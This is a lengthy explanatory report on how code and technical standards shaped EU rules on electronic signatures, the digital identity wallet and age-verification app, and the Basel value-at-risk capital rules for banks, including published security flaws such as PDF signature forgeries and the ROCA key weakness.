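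The European Commission's *eSignature FAQ* describes three legal levels of electronic signature. A name typed under an email may be a *simple* signature. An *advanced* signature must identify the signer, stay under the signer's control and reveal later changes to the document. A *qualified* signature also needs a certificate from an audited provider and a certified device. Only a qualified signature has the legal effect of a handwritten one throughout the EU, but courts cannot reject the other two just because they are electronic.

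### Whether the code shaped the rule

Software also needs an agreed way to store a signature in a file. Well before eIDAS, the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) had specified XAdES for XML documents, CAdES for files of any type and PAdES for PDFs, along with ASiC, a container for several files. ETSI built on older work. PAdES, for example, extends the PDF signatures in an international standard, ISO 32000-1, as ETSI's *Elektronski podpisi in infrastruktura (ESI)* (2016) records. Estonians had already been signing with a national program, DigiDoc, since 2002, and programmers could already use general libraries such as Bouncy Castle for cryptography and PDFBox for PDFs, which DSS now uses.

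The European Commission stepped in because national authorities signed documents in different formats, which other countries' systems could not always read. Its *Commission Decision of 25 February 2011* (2011) required member states, from that August, to be able to process the basic forms of XAdES, CAdES and PAdES when a business submitted a document signed by another state's authorities. To help them do so, the Commission commissioned the software that became DSS. This software was therefore written after the rule, which covered formats that already existed.

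The next steps followed the same order. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 17 March 2014* (2014) replaced the basic forms with four ETSI "baseline profiles", which narrow the options within each format so that programs from different makers give conflicting results less often. The September 2015 decision under eIDAS required public bodies that ask for advanced signatures online to accept the same four profiles, in the same versions.

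According to the release notes on the European Commission's *Digital Signature Service* page, the developers had planned DSS 5.0 around ETSI's newer standards. Because the 2015 decision named the older profiles, they aligned the release with those and called it 4.6. They expected the Commission to switch to the newer standards in 2016, but it did so only in February 2026.

In two places, the code did come before the law. eIDAS sets conditions for a qualified signature but doesn't specify how a program should use the trusted lists to decide whether a signature meets them. DSS 5.0, released in April 2017, included a procedure for this from an ETSI draft. ETSI published the finished specification in May 2021, and the EU adopted it into law in September 2025. For four years, developers who built on DSS applied a reading of the regulation that neither a published standard nor a legal act had endorsed.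 The European Commission openly called it an interpretation, which it had worked out with experts in the field. The code and the final specification both derive from the same draft, so their agreement is only weak evidence that the code shaped the rule.

The other case is JAdES, a signature format for JSON, the text format that many web services use to exchange data. DSS supported a draft of JAdES in February 2021, five years before the law listed it. When the Commission adopted JAdES, it rewrote one clause so that the signer's certificate chain could go in either the signed or the unsigned part of the header. On this change DSS followed the regulation, adding support for the unsigned position six months later, in August 2026.

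No EU rule requires anyone to use DSS. The Commission offers it both as a library to build into other products and as a reference implementation for developers who write their own. The European e-SENS project based its signing software on DSS, as its *SD-DSS change request* describes. A copy also runs on Iceland's public-services domain, where island.is' *Digital Signature Service (DSS)* lists its features. The European Commission's *e-Signature Verification and Validation*, part of the EU's reference architecture for public IT systems, gives DSS as its example of validation software. A developer whose program disagrees with DSS will probably have to explain why. But public bodies must also accept a format not listed in the law if the state where the signer's provider is based offers a free online way to validate it.

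### Validating the contract

Jonas receives the signed PDF and loads it into validation software. ETSI (2024) sets out the technical procedure, and a separate ETSI specification adds the checks for qualified status. In simplified form, the software:

1. finds the signature in the PDF, the part of the file it covers and the certificate that goes with it;
2. recomputes the hash and tests the signature with Ines's public key;
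3. traces her certificate to a provider on Portugal's trusted list and checks that it has not expired;
4. obtains the provider's latest information on whether it has revoked the certificate;
5. establishes the earliest time at which the signature provably existed, using the timestamp if there is one and the present moment if not;
6. checks that both the certificate and the device holding the key had qualified status at that time.

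The technical checks end in one of three results. TOTAL-PASSED means the signature meets every condition. TOTAL-FAILED means the hash does not match, the signature is too malformed to process, or there is proof that the certificate was already invalid when the signer used it. INDETERMINATE means the software lacks the information to decide.

Suppose Ines signs a contract on 3 March, loses her signing card and has the provider revoke the certificate on 10 March. Jonas checks the signature on 20 March. If it has no timestamp, the result is indeterminate, because a thief could have signed on 15 March with the computer's clock set back. With a timestamp from 3 March, the same signature passes. A signature can also pass the technical checks without being qualified. If Ines had used a non-qualified certificate, her signature might still be a valid advanced signature, and whether that was enough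 would depend on what the law requires for the contract.

Revocation data is always slightly out of date, so someone has to decide how old it can be. The 2021 ETSI specification set the limit at zero, which made even an hour-old revocation list too old for checking a fresh signature without a timestamp. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/1945* (2025) raised the limit to 24 hours. ETSI's own revision, *Electronic Signatures and Trust Infrastructures (ESI); Signature Policies; Part 4* (2026), lets the user choose between an immediate answer based on data up to 24 hours old and an answer that uses newer data but may take a day. A user who chooses the immediate answer accepts that a card stolen in the morning may still produce a signature that passes that afternoon.

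If the signature passes validation, Jonas knows that someone signed this file with the key belonging to Ines's certificate while the certificate was valid. The result doesn't establish that her screen showed a fee of €18,000, that she understood a contract written in German, or that she typed the PIN herself. ETSI explicitly leaves the legal validity of a signature out of scope. The creation procedure includes a step for presenting the document before signing, and ETSI (2016) sets requirements for signing applications, but Jonas's software can't check what appeared on Ines's screen. Every recipient can also see Ines's name in the certificate, which makes her documents easy to link, a problem that also arises with the EU identity wallet.

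Neither a handwritten nor an electronic signature proves that the signer understood the document. To ensure that the parties know what they are signing, a law may require a notary to read the document to them, and eIDAS leaves such national requirements in place. Signature software does not check the signer's understanding, but there is little sign that it has replaced anyone who did.

### Signed PDFs with altered text

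A signature that passes validation should at least guarantee that Jonas and Ines see the same text. Between 2019 and 2021, researchers at Ruhr University Bochum in Germany showed that many PDF programs did not reliably guarantee it.

A PDF signature sits inside the file it protects, so it can't cover itself. If Ines's contract is 100,000 bytes long and the signature fills 16,000 of them, the hash covers the other 84,000. PDF also lets programs save changes by adding them at the end of the file, which is how a second person can sign a contract without invalidating the first signature. If Jonas adds 2,000 bytes that redraw the page with a fee of €8,000, the hash still matches because the original 84,000 bytes have not changed. A PDF viewer has to detect the extra bytes and determine whether the signature permits that kind of change.

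In their 2019 study, the researchers tried three kinds of forgery. They appended content as Jonas did, damaged the signature data so that a viewer would skip the check but still report success, or moved the signed bytes so that the viewer displayed something else. At least one forgery worked on 21 of the 22 desktop viewers and six of the eight online validation services they tested. One reason, they suggested, was that no standard algorithm existed for verifying PDF signatures, so each company had written its own.

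ETSI had published a general validation procedure in July 2012, but it did not fill the gap. Its current version does not cover the format and encoding of documents, where most of the problems were. Still, the main fault in 2019 was in the PDF viewers' code, and the vendors fixed it with updates. Certification played no part because PDF viewers do not need a certificate.

The flaws described in the two studies from 2021 are harder to blame on programmers, because the PDF standard itself allowed changes that a reader could not tell from the original text. In a *shadow attack*, the forger prepares the document before anyone signs it. Jonas could send Ines a contract with a second fee hidden behind the visible €18,000, wait for her signature, and then append a small change that reveals the hidden figure. This worked on 16 of 29 viewers, although the documents followed the PDF specification.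 The other study examined *certified* PDFs, whose author allows certain later changes, such as comments or further signatures. The researchers covered the original text with permitted comments in 15 of 26 viewers, and with extra signature fields in eight. When they also exploited programming errors, only two viewers resisted every attack.

DSS also needed repairs. After an earlier Bochum assessment, the European Commission issued patches in October 2018 against several attacks, including one that makes software check one part of an XML file and use another. DSS began detecting shadow attacks in February 2021, prohibited changes to a signed PDF in March 2022, and altered comments in September 2024. The legal list of formats stayed as it was in 2015 throughout those years, so a public body could accept every format on the list and still use software that missed the forgeries.

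ETSI now requires a validation report on a qualified signature to present the data that the signature covers. Jonas's trick depends on showing the reader something other than that data, so a program that follows the requirement should expose the trick.

### Weak keys in certified chips

The PDF attacks did not compromise Ines's private key. In 2017, researchers from Masaryk University in the Czech Republic and partner institutions found a way to calculate RSA private keys from their public keys when the keys had been generated by a software library in chips from the German manufacturer Infineon. The flaw became known as ROCA.

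Finding large random primes is slow on a smartcard, so the library took a shortcut. It built each prime p in the form

p = k × M + (65537ᵃ mod M)

and chose only k and a at random. For the common 2,048-bit keys, M was the product of the first 126 primes. A small version shows the problem. With M = 2 × 3 × 5 × 7 = 210, an ordinary prime larger than 7 can leave any of 48 remainders when divided by 210, but the powers of 65537 leave only 12. With the real M, the library could reach only a minute fraction of the possible primes. The product of two such primes has the same pattern, so anyone who knows about it can recognise a weak key from the public half almost instantly.

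Recovering the private key took much more work but was affordable. The researchers estimated that a 2,048-bit key would take at most about 140 years on a single processor core. An attacker could split the job among many rented machines for roughly $20,000 to $40,000 at 2017 prices.

The flaw affected about 750,000 Estonian identity cards. Estonia has 1.3 million people, who use the cards to sign contracts and vote online. The authorities learned of the flaw at the end of August 2017 and suspended the affected certificates in early November. Cardholders could update their cards online or at an office and receive new keys based on elliptic curves, which did not rely on the faulty prime generator. The authorities reported no known misuse.

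An attacker who had recovered Ines's private key could have made signatures that passed every step of Jonas's check. The validation software would have worked as designed, because ETSI's validation procedure doesn't cover key generation. The defect was in Infineon's code, but certification most clearly failed. The chips had passed an evaluation meant to find such weaknesses under Common Criteria, the international scheme for certifying security products. The sixth step in Jonas's check covers only whether the device has qualified status, so for the quality of the key it is in effect a process check that relies on somebody else's earlier approval.

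A card issuer with a certificate has little reason to test the keys itself. But showing that certification displaced issuers' own testing would require evidence that they tested keys more thoroughly before certification existed, and they may well not have. The researchers found the pattern by studying keys the chips had produced, without seeing the library's source code.

### Laws with and without a named technology

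Utah's Digital Signature Act of 1995, the first of its kind, wrote a specific technology into law. It gave legal effect to signatures made with public-key cryptography and backed by certificates from state-licensed companies. Few companies sought a licence, and online businesses came to rely on passwords and "I agree" buttons instead. Utah repealed the act in 2006.

By then Congress had taken the opposite approach. The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 defines an electronic signature as a "sound, symbol, or process" that a person attaches to a record with the intent to sign it. Nobody may deny a signature legal effect solely because it is electronic, and states may not override the act with laws that favour one technology. A typed name or a click is enough. No library can determine what counts as a signature under such a law, and a flaw in one company's chip can't put a whole country's signatures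 in doubt. But a person can easily deny having clicked, so a business that wants to enforce the contract may have to prove who did, often with logs from its signing service.

eIDAS lies between the two. It admits every kind of electronic signature as evidence but gives the strongest legal effect to one that, in practice, depends on public-key cryptography. The regulation itself names no format. The Commission lists standards in separate implementing acts, which it can replace without reopening the regulation. Most of the current lists date from 2025 and 2026:

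| Subject | ETSI standards that EU law cites |
|---|---|
| Signature formats | XAdES: EN 319 132-1 V1.3.1; CAdES: EN 319 122-1 V1.3.1; PAdES: EN 319 142-1 V1.2.1; JAdES: TS 119 182-1 V1.2.1 |
| Containers for signed files | ASiC: EN 319 162-1 V1.1.1, with part of EN 319 162-2 V1.1.1 |
| Validation of qualified signatures | TS 119 172-4 V1.1.1 and TS 119 102-2 V1.4.1, applied with EN 319 102-1 V1.4.1 |
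| Qualified validation services | TS 119 441 V1.2.1 and TS 119 172-4 V1.1.1 |
| Qualified timestamps | EN 319 421 V1.3.1 and EN 319 422 V1.1.1 |
| Trusted lists | TS 119 612 V2.4.1 |

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/248* (2026) sets the formats. Public bodies must accept the new versions from 23 February 2027, and they must still accept the 2015 versions for signatures created before 23 February 2028. Validation software that follows the cited standards is presumed to comply with eIDAS, in much the same way that products can be presumed to conform. For this presumption, the European Commission made one of ETSI's recommendations compulsory, so validation programs must now also meet the 2016 requirements for signing and validation applications to qualify.

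Fixed version numbers give developers a stable target, but they go out of date, as the 1969 sampling guide in the US radiation rule did. ETSI replaced its 2021 specification for qualified signatures in February 2026, less than five months after the European Commission had cited it. The validation rules refer to version 2.3.1 of the trusted-list format, but the lists had to move to version 2.4.1 by 29 April 2026. The Commission warned developers that software might no longer be able to read the lists if they had not updated it.

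## The EU identity wallet and age-check app

The European Commission started on the technical design of the EU Digital Identity Wallet almost three years before the law was final, whereas it wrote its signature software after the rules on signature formats. The wallet is a phone app that will let people keep official documents, such as an identity card or a driving licence, and use them to prove facts about themselves to websites and offices.

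| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 3 June 2021 | The Commission recommends that member states develop a common technical toolbox |
| 22 February 2022 | First outline of the Architecture and Reference Framework; call for pilot projects |
| 26 January 2023 | National experts adopt version 1.0 of the framework |
| 11 April 2024 | The European Parliament and Council adopt the wallet regulation |
| June 2024 | Cryptographers object to the framework's privacy design |
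| 28 November 2024 | The Commission adopts the first implementing acts, which set the technical details |
| 15 July 2026 | The Commission amends those acts |
| 24 December 2026 | Deadline for member states to offer a wallet |

### A design that came before the law

The European Commission asked member states in *Commission Recommendation (EU) 2021/946* (2021) to start work on shared standards while legislators were still considering its proposal. The main product was the Architecture and Reference Framework (ARF), a technical plan for the wallet. The Commission first outlined the plan in *European Digital Identity Architecture and Reference Framework* (2022) and invited bids for large pilot projects the same day. A later edition, the Commission's *Architecture and Reference Framework*, explains that the pilots were to use a reference implementation of the wallet and give feedback on the plan.

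Version 1.0 of the eIDAS Expert Group's *Architecture and Reference Framework* (2023) carried a disclaimer that it did not imply "any formal agreement" on its content or on the proposed law. Two weeks after the group adopted this version, the Commission announced that developers would use it to build a prototype wallet (EU Reporter, *European Digital Identity Wallets*).

*Regulation (EU) 2024/1183* (2024) then set out what wallets must do, mostly in general terms, and gave the Commission about seven months to list the technical standards. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2982* (2024) stated that the specifications "rely on" the existing toolbox work, in particular the ARF. It named two international standards written for driving licences on phones, ISO/IEC 18013-5 and its extension 18013-7, for showing a credential to a website or an official.

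The Commission itself therefore identifies the ARF, a plan rather than software, as the source of its rules. The reference code also follows the ARF, so, as with DSS, agreement between the code and the law is weak evidence that the law was based on the code.

Changes to the ARF still lead to changes in the law. In 2026 the Commission explained an amendment to another of the wallet acts by saying in a recital that the ARF had "evolved significantly". Europalov, a Norwegian site that tracks EU law, reproduces the recital. But the early start has not produced wallets on time. According to Euronews' *EU digital wallet* (2026), 24 of the 27 member states will miss the December deadline. A Latvian official quoted in Daily Baltic's *EU digital identity wallet likely to launch in first half of 2027* (2026) said that practically no country would meet it. The Commission was still working on certification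 requirements at the time.

### Why a signature can identify its holder

The regulation has an unusually specific privacy rule. Once someone has a credential, neither its issuer nor anyone else may obtain data that allows the person's transactions "to be tracked, linked or correlated", unless the person explicitly agrees. When a service doesn't need to identify the user, the wallet must also support techniques that ensure *unlinkability*, meaning that nobody can tie two uses of a credential to the same person. The text published in 2024 mistakenly said "unlikeability", which the EU corrected a year later.

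Elena, a hypothetical wallet user, wants to prove to an online wine shop that she is over 18 without giving her name. The authority that issued her credential hashed each fact about her with a random number and signed the list of hashes. Her wallet sends the shop the list, the signature, and one fact, "over 18", with its random number. The shop hashes the fact with its number, finds the result on the list, and checks the signature. It can't read the other facts because it doesn't have their random numbers.

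The signature, however, is a long number that no other credential has. If Elena shows the same credential to a dating site the next day, the site receives the same number. The two companies can compare records and see that the same person visited both, and if one knows her name, the other can learn it. The issuing authority can also recognise the number, because it made the signature.

The usual fix is to issue credentials in batches. The authority gives Elena's wallet, say, thirty credentials that state the same facts but have different random numbers, keys and signatures, and the wallet uses each one once. The shop and the dating site then hold different numbers, so they can't match them. Flamini, Lehmann and Zacharakis (2026), in *Anonymous Credentials for the EUDI Wallet*, point out that this takes a lot of signing. A country with ten million users would have to produce 300 million signatures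 for one round of batches.

Batches don't stop the authority from linking Elena's visits, because it made all thirty signatures and may have kept a list. If it did, and the shop and the dating site each send it the number they received, it can tell them that both visitors were Elena. She can't check whether such a list exists.

The implementing act's requirement is narrower than the regulation's. It covers only unlinkability when a user presents credentials "across different wallet-relying parties", meaning the services that check them, and batches can provide that. The regulation's ban on tracking also covers issuers, and batches offer no technical protection against an issuer that keeps records and receives data from the services.

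Checking that a credential is still valid can also leak information. The EU's data protection supervisor, the EDPS (2026), warned that if the wine shop looks up Elena's credential online at every purchase, whoever runs the credential register can learn where she shops. Credentials that expire quickly avoid the lookup. Under the amended rules, issuers don't have to offer revocation for credentials that last 24 hours or less, though the wallet then has to keep fetching new ones.

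### Proving a fact without showing the signature

With an *anonymous credential*, the wallet sends the shop a *zero-knowledge proof* instead of the signature. The proof shows that Elena holds a validly signed "over 18" credential and reveals nothing else.

A simpler proof of the same kind shows how this is possible. Suppose Elena wants to prove that she knows a secret number, 7, without revealing it. Everyone knows the value 13, which she calculated as 2⁷ mod 23.

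1. Elena picks a random number, 4, and sends 2⁴ mod 23 = 16.
2. The shop sends back a random challenge, 3.
3. Elena computes 4 + 3 × 7 = 25. Powers of 2 mod 23 repeat every 11 steps, so she subtracts 22 and sends 3.
4. The shop checks that 2³ equals 16 × 13³ mod 23. Both come to 8.

Someone who didn't know the 7 could pass only by guessing the challenge in advance. The shop can't work out the 7 from Elena's answer, because her random 4 hides it, and real systems use numbers too large to guess. Elena picks a new random number each time, and any two conversations have only the public 13 in common.

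BBS, a signature scheme designed for anonymous credentials, also removes the fixed value. The wallet masks the signature with new random factors at each use, so even the authority that made the signature can't recognise it. The wallet then proves, in much the same way, that the masked version comes from a valid signature.

### The cryptographers' feedback

Practical schemes of this kind have existed for about 25 years, but few organisations use them, as the EDPS's *TechDispatch #3/2025* (2025) acknowledges. In June 2024, two months after legislators adopted the regulation, a group of cryptographers told the wallet's designers that the ARF could not deliver the unlinkability the regulation required, and urged them to use anonymous credentials. One of the group later argued against relying on ISO/IEC 18013-5 alone in Partisia's *A cryptographer's feedback on the European Digital Identity Framework*.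 In July 2024, *Follow-up to Cryptographers’ Feedback on the EUDI ARF* (2024) proposed a way to make anonymous credentials work with the secure hardware in phones.

Flamini and colleagues criticize the design but list the designers' reasons for staying with conventional signatures. The first wallets focus on national identity data, which must meet the EU's highest assurance level. The designers could use only algorithms on an EU list of "Agreed Cryptographic Mechanisms", which contained no zero-knowledge proofs. The secure chips in phones didn't support such proofs either.

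The chip is needed because anyone can copy a digital file. If Elena could give copies of her credential to a thousand teenagers, unlinkability would keep anyone from noticing. A wallet therefore ties the credential to a secret key that never leaves the chip and that the chip signs with at each use. Phone chips sign with ECDSA, a conventional signature method that is hard to combine with zero-knowledge proofs.

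The designers also had little time. The regulation required the implementing acts by 21 November 2024, five months after the feedback, and the standards bodies had not finished specifying BBS. Redesigning a wallet for 27 countries that quickly would have been reckless. The approved list is a weaker excuse because European cybersecurity authorities write it and can add to it, although they have good reason to be slow to approve new cryptography. The designers could also argue that unlinkability would do little for people opening bank accounts, since the bank has to know their names.

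### What has changed since 2024

The hardware objection has lost most of its force. Flamini and colleagues now describe several ways to combine zero-knowledge proofs with the chips already in phones, and give rough estimates of the cost:

| Issuer signs with | Phone chip signs with | Time per proof | Size of proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBS | A method suited to such proofs, which phone chips lack | 10 milliseconds | 1 kB |
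| BBS | ECDSA | 350 milliseconds | 1.5 to 125 kB, depending on the technique |
| ECDSA | ECDSA | 400 milliseconds | 300 kB |

The last option needs no change to how authorities issue credentials, and a 0.4-second wait would hardly bother a customer. A proof from an anonymous credential normally reveals which authority signed the credential, and so perhaps the user's nationality. The researchers have also found a way to hide this, so Elena can now prove that one of up to 64 authorities signed her credential without revealing which one. The proof is smaller than 5 kB.

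A sufficiently powerful quantum computer could forge proofs of this type, although it could not unmask people who had used them earlier. The standards are also unfinished, with the Internet Engineering Task Force still working on BBS and ETSI on a separate standard for a wallet with zero-knowledge proofs.

The law has changed less than the research. In December 2025 ETSI published a standard for credential formats that mentioned BBS as an option in section 7.4, and the EDPS welcomed this when the European Commission consulted it on the draft amendments. But the July 2026 amendments to *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2979* (2024) apply only clauses 2 to 6 of the standard's next version. The Commission now also requires ECDSA for the signed statements used to verify the wallet itself, and it refers to the "batch size" each issuer sets. The act now also includes the approved list,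 which used to constrain the designers, at least for the link between the app and its secure component.

Member states may still add anonymous credentials, and a recital in the regulation says they should integrate zero-knowledge proofs. A developer who follows only the annexes will produce a wallet with neither. Moro (2026) finds that the ARF's default formats fall short of true cryptographic unlinkability. This is the lock-in Arthur described, with the added legal step that the annexes have turned several of the early design choices into requirements.

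Certification is unlikely to correct this. The regulation does not include the paragraph on tracking and unlinkability among the provisions that outside bodies must certify. Wallet providers can choose whether to have their data processing certified under data protection law. Before certification, wallets will go through shared functional tests. The OpenID Foundation's *Invitation to Contribute to the EUDI Wallet Functional Conformance Assessment Framework (FCAF)* (2026) describes these as black-box tests, in which the tester observes only the wallet's external behavior. Biometric Update's *Conformance framework for EU Digital Identity Wallets arrives with ARF v3.0* reports that the tests do not cover privacy or cybersecurity. A black-box test could confirm that Elena's wallet sends a new signature each time, but it could not show whether the authority kept a list.

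This is a serious omission for a property that the law names explicitly. It isn't displacement, because nobody used to test identity cards for linkability. A shop assistant who glances at a plastic card keeps no copy of it, so the wallet itself creates most of the risk that the regulation forbids. Those who do examine linkability, including the EDPS, academic cryptographers and the digital-rights group epicenter.works (*eIDAS*, 2026), have kept publishing objections since the ARF appeared, but they can't withhold a certificate.

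### The age-verification app

Flamini and colleagues think anonymous credentials should start with online age checks, where a site doesn't need the user's name and a forged proof does less harm than at a bank. The Commission already publishes the code for an app that only checks age. King & Spalding's *When Regulators Build the Age Verification App* (2026) describes it as free, open-source and built on the same technical foundations as the wallets.

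The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, requires platforms open to minors to give them a high level of privacy, safety and security. It doesn't specify how platforms should establish users' ages. In July 2025 the Commission issued guidelines that recommend age verification for services such as pornography and gambling. They present the app as an example of a compliant method and a reference for other methods. Platforms may use a different method if it is comparably reliable and respects privacy.

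The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission uses them to judge whether platforms comply, and it enforces the act itself against the largest platforms. Its role is like that of the city inspector in the ticket example, but the Commission also developed the age-check app.

On 15 April 2026, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen announced that the app was "technically ready" and that platforms had "no more excuses". Researchers reported flaws within hours. In *The EU's Age Verification App Was Hacked in Two Minutes*, Zukas (2026) describes how the security consultant Paul Moore got past the app's protection by deleting two values from an unencrypted settings file. The file also held the counter that limits PIN attempts and the switch for the fingerprint check. CyberInsider's *EU's official age verification app found exposing sensitive user data* reports that the flaws could also expose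 biometric data, although according to the official documentation the app stored no personal data.

Two days after the announcement, the Commission said it was updating the app, according to RTÉ's *EU updates age-check app after vulnerabilities found*. heise's *EU age verification app* recounts that the Commission also said the hackers had tested an outdated demo. The hackers denied this, and the Commission later said that the "final version" online was still a demo. That is a reasonable defence of unfinished code, but it is hard to reconcile with describing the app as "technically ready".

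Programmers can fix a settings file quickly, but Zukas mentions a harder problem. An analysis in March 2026 found that the app cannot verify that the passport check on the user's phone took place. If so, a teenager might obtain an age credential without an adult's passport. The report comes from the blog of a company that sells VPNs, which people use to get round age checks, so it needs confirmation from someone without a commercial interest in the matter.

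Even a flawless version of the app would establish only that an adult enrolled, not that an adult is now looking at the screen. The cryptographer Olivier Blazy gave heise the example of an uncle who proves his age in the app and whose nephew then unlocks the phone and uses the proof.

Whether that is displacement depends on what a site did before. The app is a clear improvement for the many sites that only asked visitors to click a button saying they were over 18. Other sites estimate age from a live camera image. This method examines the person present, but it requires a face scan and makes mistakes near the age limit. If a site replaces the camera with the app, nobody checks who is holding the phone any more. There is no good evidence yet of how many sites will do so, because governments or companies have to adapt the app's code before the public can use it. Matheson's *European Commission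 announces age verification app for children* lists France, Germany, Denmark, Spain and Ireland among the countries that plan to build the app into their national wallets.

Other methods therefore remain lawful, but a platform that chooses one must show that it is as good as the Commission's. Platforms are under growing pressure to use the Commission's method instead. When the European Commission (2026) urged member states on 29 April 2026 to speed up the rollout, it also pointed to its preliminary finding that Meta had failed to keep children under 13 off Instagram and Facebook. Whichever method it chooses, a very large platform that requires users to authenticate themselves will have to accept the wallet from anyone who asks to use it.

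## Bank risk models and the value-at-risk rule

The European Commission wrote its age-check app itself, whereas bank supervisors in the 1990s let large banks use programs they had built to calculate part of the capital they were legally required to hold. *Capital* is money from shareholders and certain long-term lenders that absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. The programs calculated *value at risk*, the loss that a portfolio should exceed on only a stated share of days. If a bank's one-day value at risk at the 99% level is $10 million, it should lose more than that on about one trading day in a hundred, or two or three days a year. The figure doesn't show how much the bank will lose on those days.

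### What J.P. Morgan gave away

By the late 1980s the American bank J.P. Morgan had a system that combined the risks of all its trading desks into one number. It replaced a cumbersome set of limits on the size of positions, as Holton (2002) recounts in *History of Value-at-Risk*. In 1993 the bank demonstrated the system at a conference, and clients asked to buy it. J.P. Morgan didn't sell software, so in October 1994 it published the method under the name RiskMetrics. It consisted of a technical document, fifty pages long according to *Return to RiskMetrics* (2001), and a free data set of volatilities and correlations. Software companies sold programs that used both.

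RiskMetrics estimates each day's volatility σ, the typical size of a daily price change, from the previous day's estimate and the previous day's return r:

σ²(today) = 0.94 × σ²(yesterday) + 0.06 × r²(yesterday)

Suppose a fund holds $10 million of shares, yesterday's volatility estimate was 1%, and the shares then fell 3%. Today's variance estimate, σ², is 0.94 × 1 + 0.06 × 9 = 1.48, so the volatility estimate, σ, is about 1.22%. If returns follow a bell curve, losses exceed 1.65σ on 5% of days, so the one-day value at risk at the 95% level rises from $165,000 to about $201,000. In a calm market the volatility estimate can shrink by up to 3% a day, so a month of quiet trading can nearly halve it.

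Holton writes that RiskMetrics was "not a technical breakthrough" and that bankers had already described more sophisticated methods. But it was free and complete, and it became the benchmark. J.P. Morgan published the method but left others to write the code, so implementations varied. In 1997, the researchers Marshall and Siegel gave the same portfolios and data to eleven companies that sold RiskMetrics software. The answers should have been identical, but their standard deviation was 1% of the median answer for currency contracts and 21% for interest-rate swaps.

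### The 1996 rule

The Basel Committee, a group of central banks and bank supervisors, agrees minimum capital rules that its members then write into national law. Its 1988 accord required capital against the risk that borrowers fail to repay, but not specifically against *market risk*, the risk of losses from changes in market prices. An amendment in January 1996 added a market risk requirement, which a bank could calculate with a standardised formula or, with its supervisor's approval, its own model.

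The Basel Committee's *Overview of the Amendment to the Capital Accord to incorporate market risks* (1996) sets out the conditions for models. A bank had to calculate value at risk every day at the 99% level, for price moves over ten trading days, using at least a year of data. Its capital charge was the higher of the previous day's figure and three times the average over the last sixty business days. The Committee allowed banks to scale a one-day figure up to ten days, usually by multiplying it by the square root of ten. With that method, a bank with a steady one-day value at risk of $10 million had a ten-day figure of $31.6 million and a capital charge of about $95 million.

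Many banks objected to the multiplier of three, and some argued that their models were precise enough not to need one. The Committee replied that extreme price moves are more common than the bell curve implies, that volatilities and correlations can change abruptly, and that models "cannot adequately capture event risk". Even a perfect model would have needed a margin. GlobalCapital's *Market Risk Capital* points out that losses should exceed a ten-day, 99% figure about once every four years, which is far too often for banks to exhaust their capital.

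To discourage banks from understating their risk, supervisors compared each day's result with the one-day value at risk and counted the *exceptions*, days on which the loss was larger. This check is called *backtesting*. The Basel Committee's *Supervisory framework for the use of “backtesting”* (1996) sorted a year of about 250 trading days into three zones:

| Exceptions | Zone | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
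| 0–4 | Green | 3 |
| 5–9 | Yellow | usually 3.40 to 3.85 |
| 10 or more | Red | 4 |

The boundaries are a compromise between flagging accurate models and missing inaccurate ones. An accurate model has a 10.8% chance of producing five or more exceptions in a year through bad luck, while a model that covers only 97% of days has a 12.8% chance of staying in the green zone. The difference between those models matters because, under a bell curve, value-at-risk at 99% is nearly 25% larger than at 97%.

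US regulators put the amendment into a binding rule in September 1996 (OCC, 1996). The Saudi central bank still uses the Committee's 1996 wording to explain the zones in its rulebook (SAMA, *Statistical considerations in defining the backtesting zones*).

### Where the rule came from

Judging by the dates, RiskMetrics could have shaped the rule. In April 1993 the Committee proposed only the standardised formula. J.P. Morgan released RiskMetrics eighteen months later, and in April 1995 the Committee proposed to accept banks' own models.

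The Basel amendment's requirements differed from RiskMetrics. RiskMetrics used a 95% confidence level and a one-day horizon, while Basel chose 99% and ten days. The RiskMetrics daily formula put a weight of 0.94 on the previous estimate, which gave the data an average age of about 17 trading days. The amendment required an average age of at least six months, so a bank that ran the formula exactly as J.P. Morgan published it would have broken the rule.

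The best explanation for the agreement between tool and rule here is a shared older source, and Holton traces several. In 1980 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) set capital charges for securities firms to cover, with 95% confidence, the losses they might suffer over 30 days. Firms began using the calculation for their own purposes and refined it. In 1986 Kenneth Garbade of Bankers Trust described a far more advanced version that could use the 99% level. A 1993 survey of 80 derivatives dealers found that 30% used value at risk to set trading limits. In July of that year the Group of Thirty, an association of senior bankers, officials and academics, recommended that dealers use value at risk together with *stress tests*, which estimate the loss in a specified disaster. The Committee said it changed its mind because the industry asked it to.

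J.P. Morgan's chairman, Dennis Weatherstone, led the Group of Thirty's study, and the bank may well have influenced the rule more through that study's advice than through RiskMetrics, the package it gave away. RiskMetrics did make value-at-risk familiar to a much wider audience just as supervisors were deciding, which could have sped up their decision.

### Two portfolios with a value at risk of zero

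Suppose portfolio A has a 0.5% chance of losing $20 million on any day, portfolio B has a 0.5% chance of losing $2 billion, and neither loses anything otherwise. Both have a 99% value at risk of zero, because each loses nothing on more than 99% of days. Applying the multiplier of three still gives zero for both.

Backtesting barely helps either. Over 250 days, each portfolio would suffer its loss once or twice on average, and the chance of five or more exceptions is under 1%. Portfolio B could lose $4 billion in two days and its model would still finish the year in the green zone. The Committee told supervisors to worry more about exceptions far above the estimate, but the zones depend only on the number of exceptions.

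*Expected shortfall* measures what value at risk leaves out. It is the average loss in the worst cases, for example the worst 2.5%. For portfolio A, those cases consist of the 0.5% in which it loses $20 million and another 2% in which it loses nothing:

(0.5 × $20 million + 2 × $0) / 2.5 = $4 million

The same calculation for B gives $400 million. If a bank replaced A with B, its value at risk would stay the same, but its expected shortfall would increase a hundredfold.

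### The warnings

Critics raised most of these problems within a few years of RiskMetrics. In 1995 Tanya Beder calculated the value at risk of three portfolios, each in sixteen ways, got inconsistent answers, and called the measure "seductive but dangerous". Holton considers her verdict harsh, because she had used different confidence levels and time periods, which were bound to give different figures. Nassim Taleb, an options trader, objected in 1997 that a single number could give managers a false sense of security. Ron Dembo, who ran a company that sold risk software, warned that forecasts of how prices move together were too unreliable to support the calculation.

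Value at risk also has a mathematical flaw. In *Coherent Measures of Risk* (1999), Philippe Artzner and colleagues showed that it can make diversification appear to increase risk. For example, if two independent loans each have a 0.7% chance of default, each has a 99% value at risk of zero. Together, they have a 1.4% chance of at least one default, so the pair's value at risk is the full amount of one loan. Expected shortfall doesn't have this flaw.

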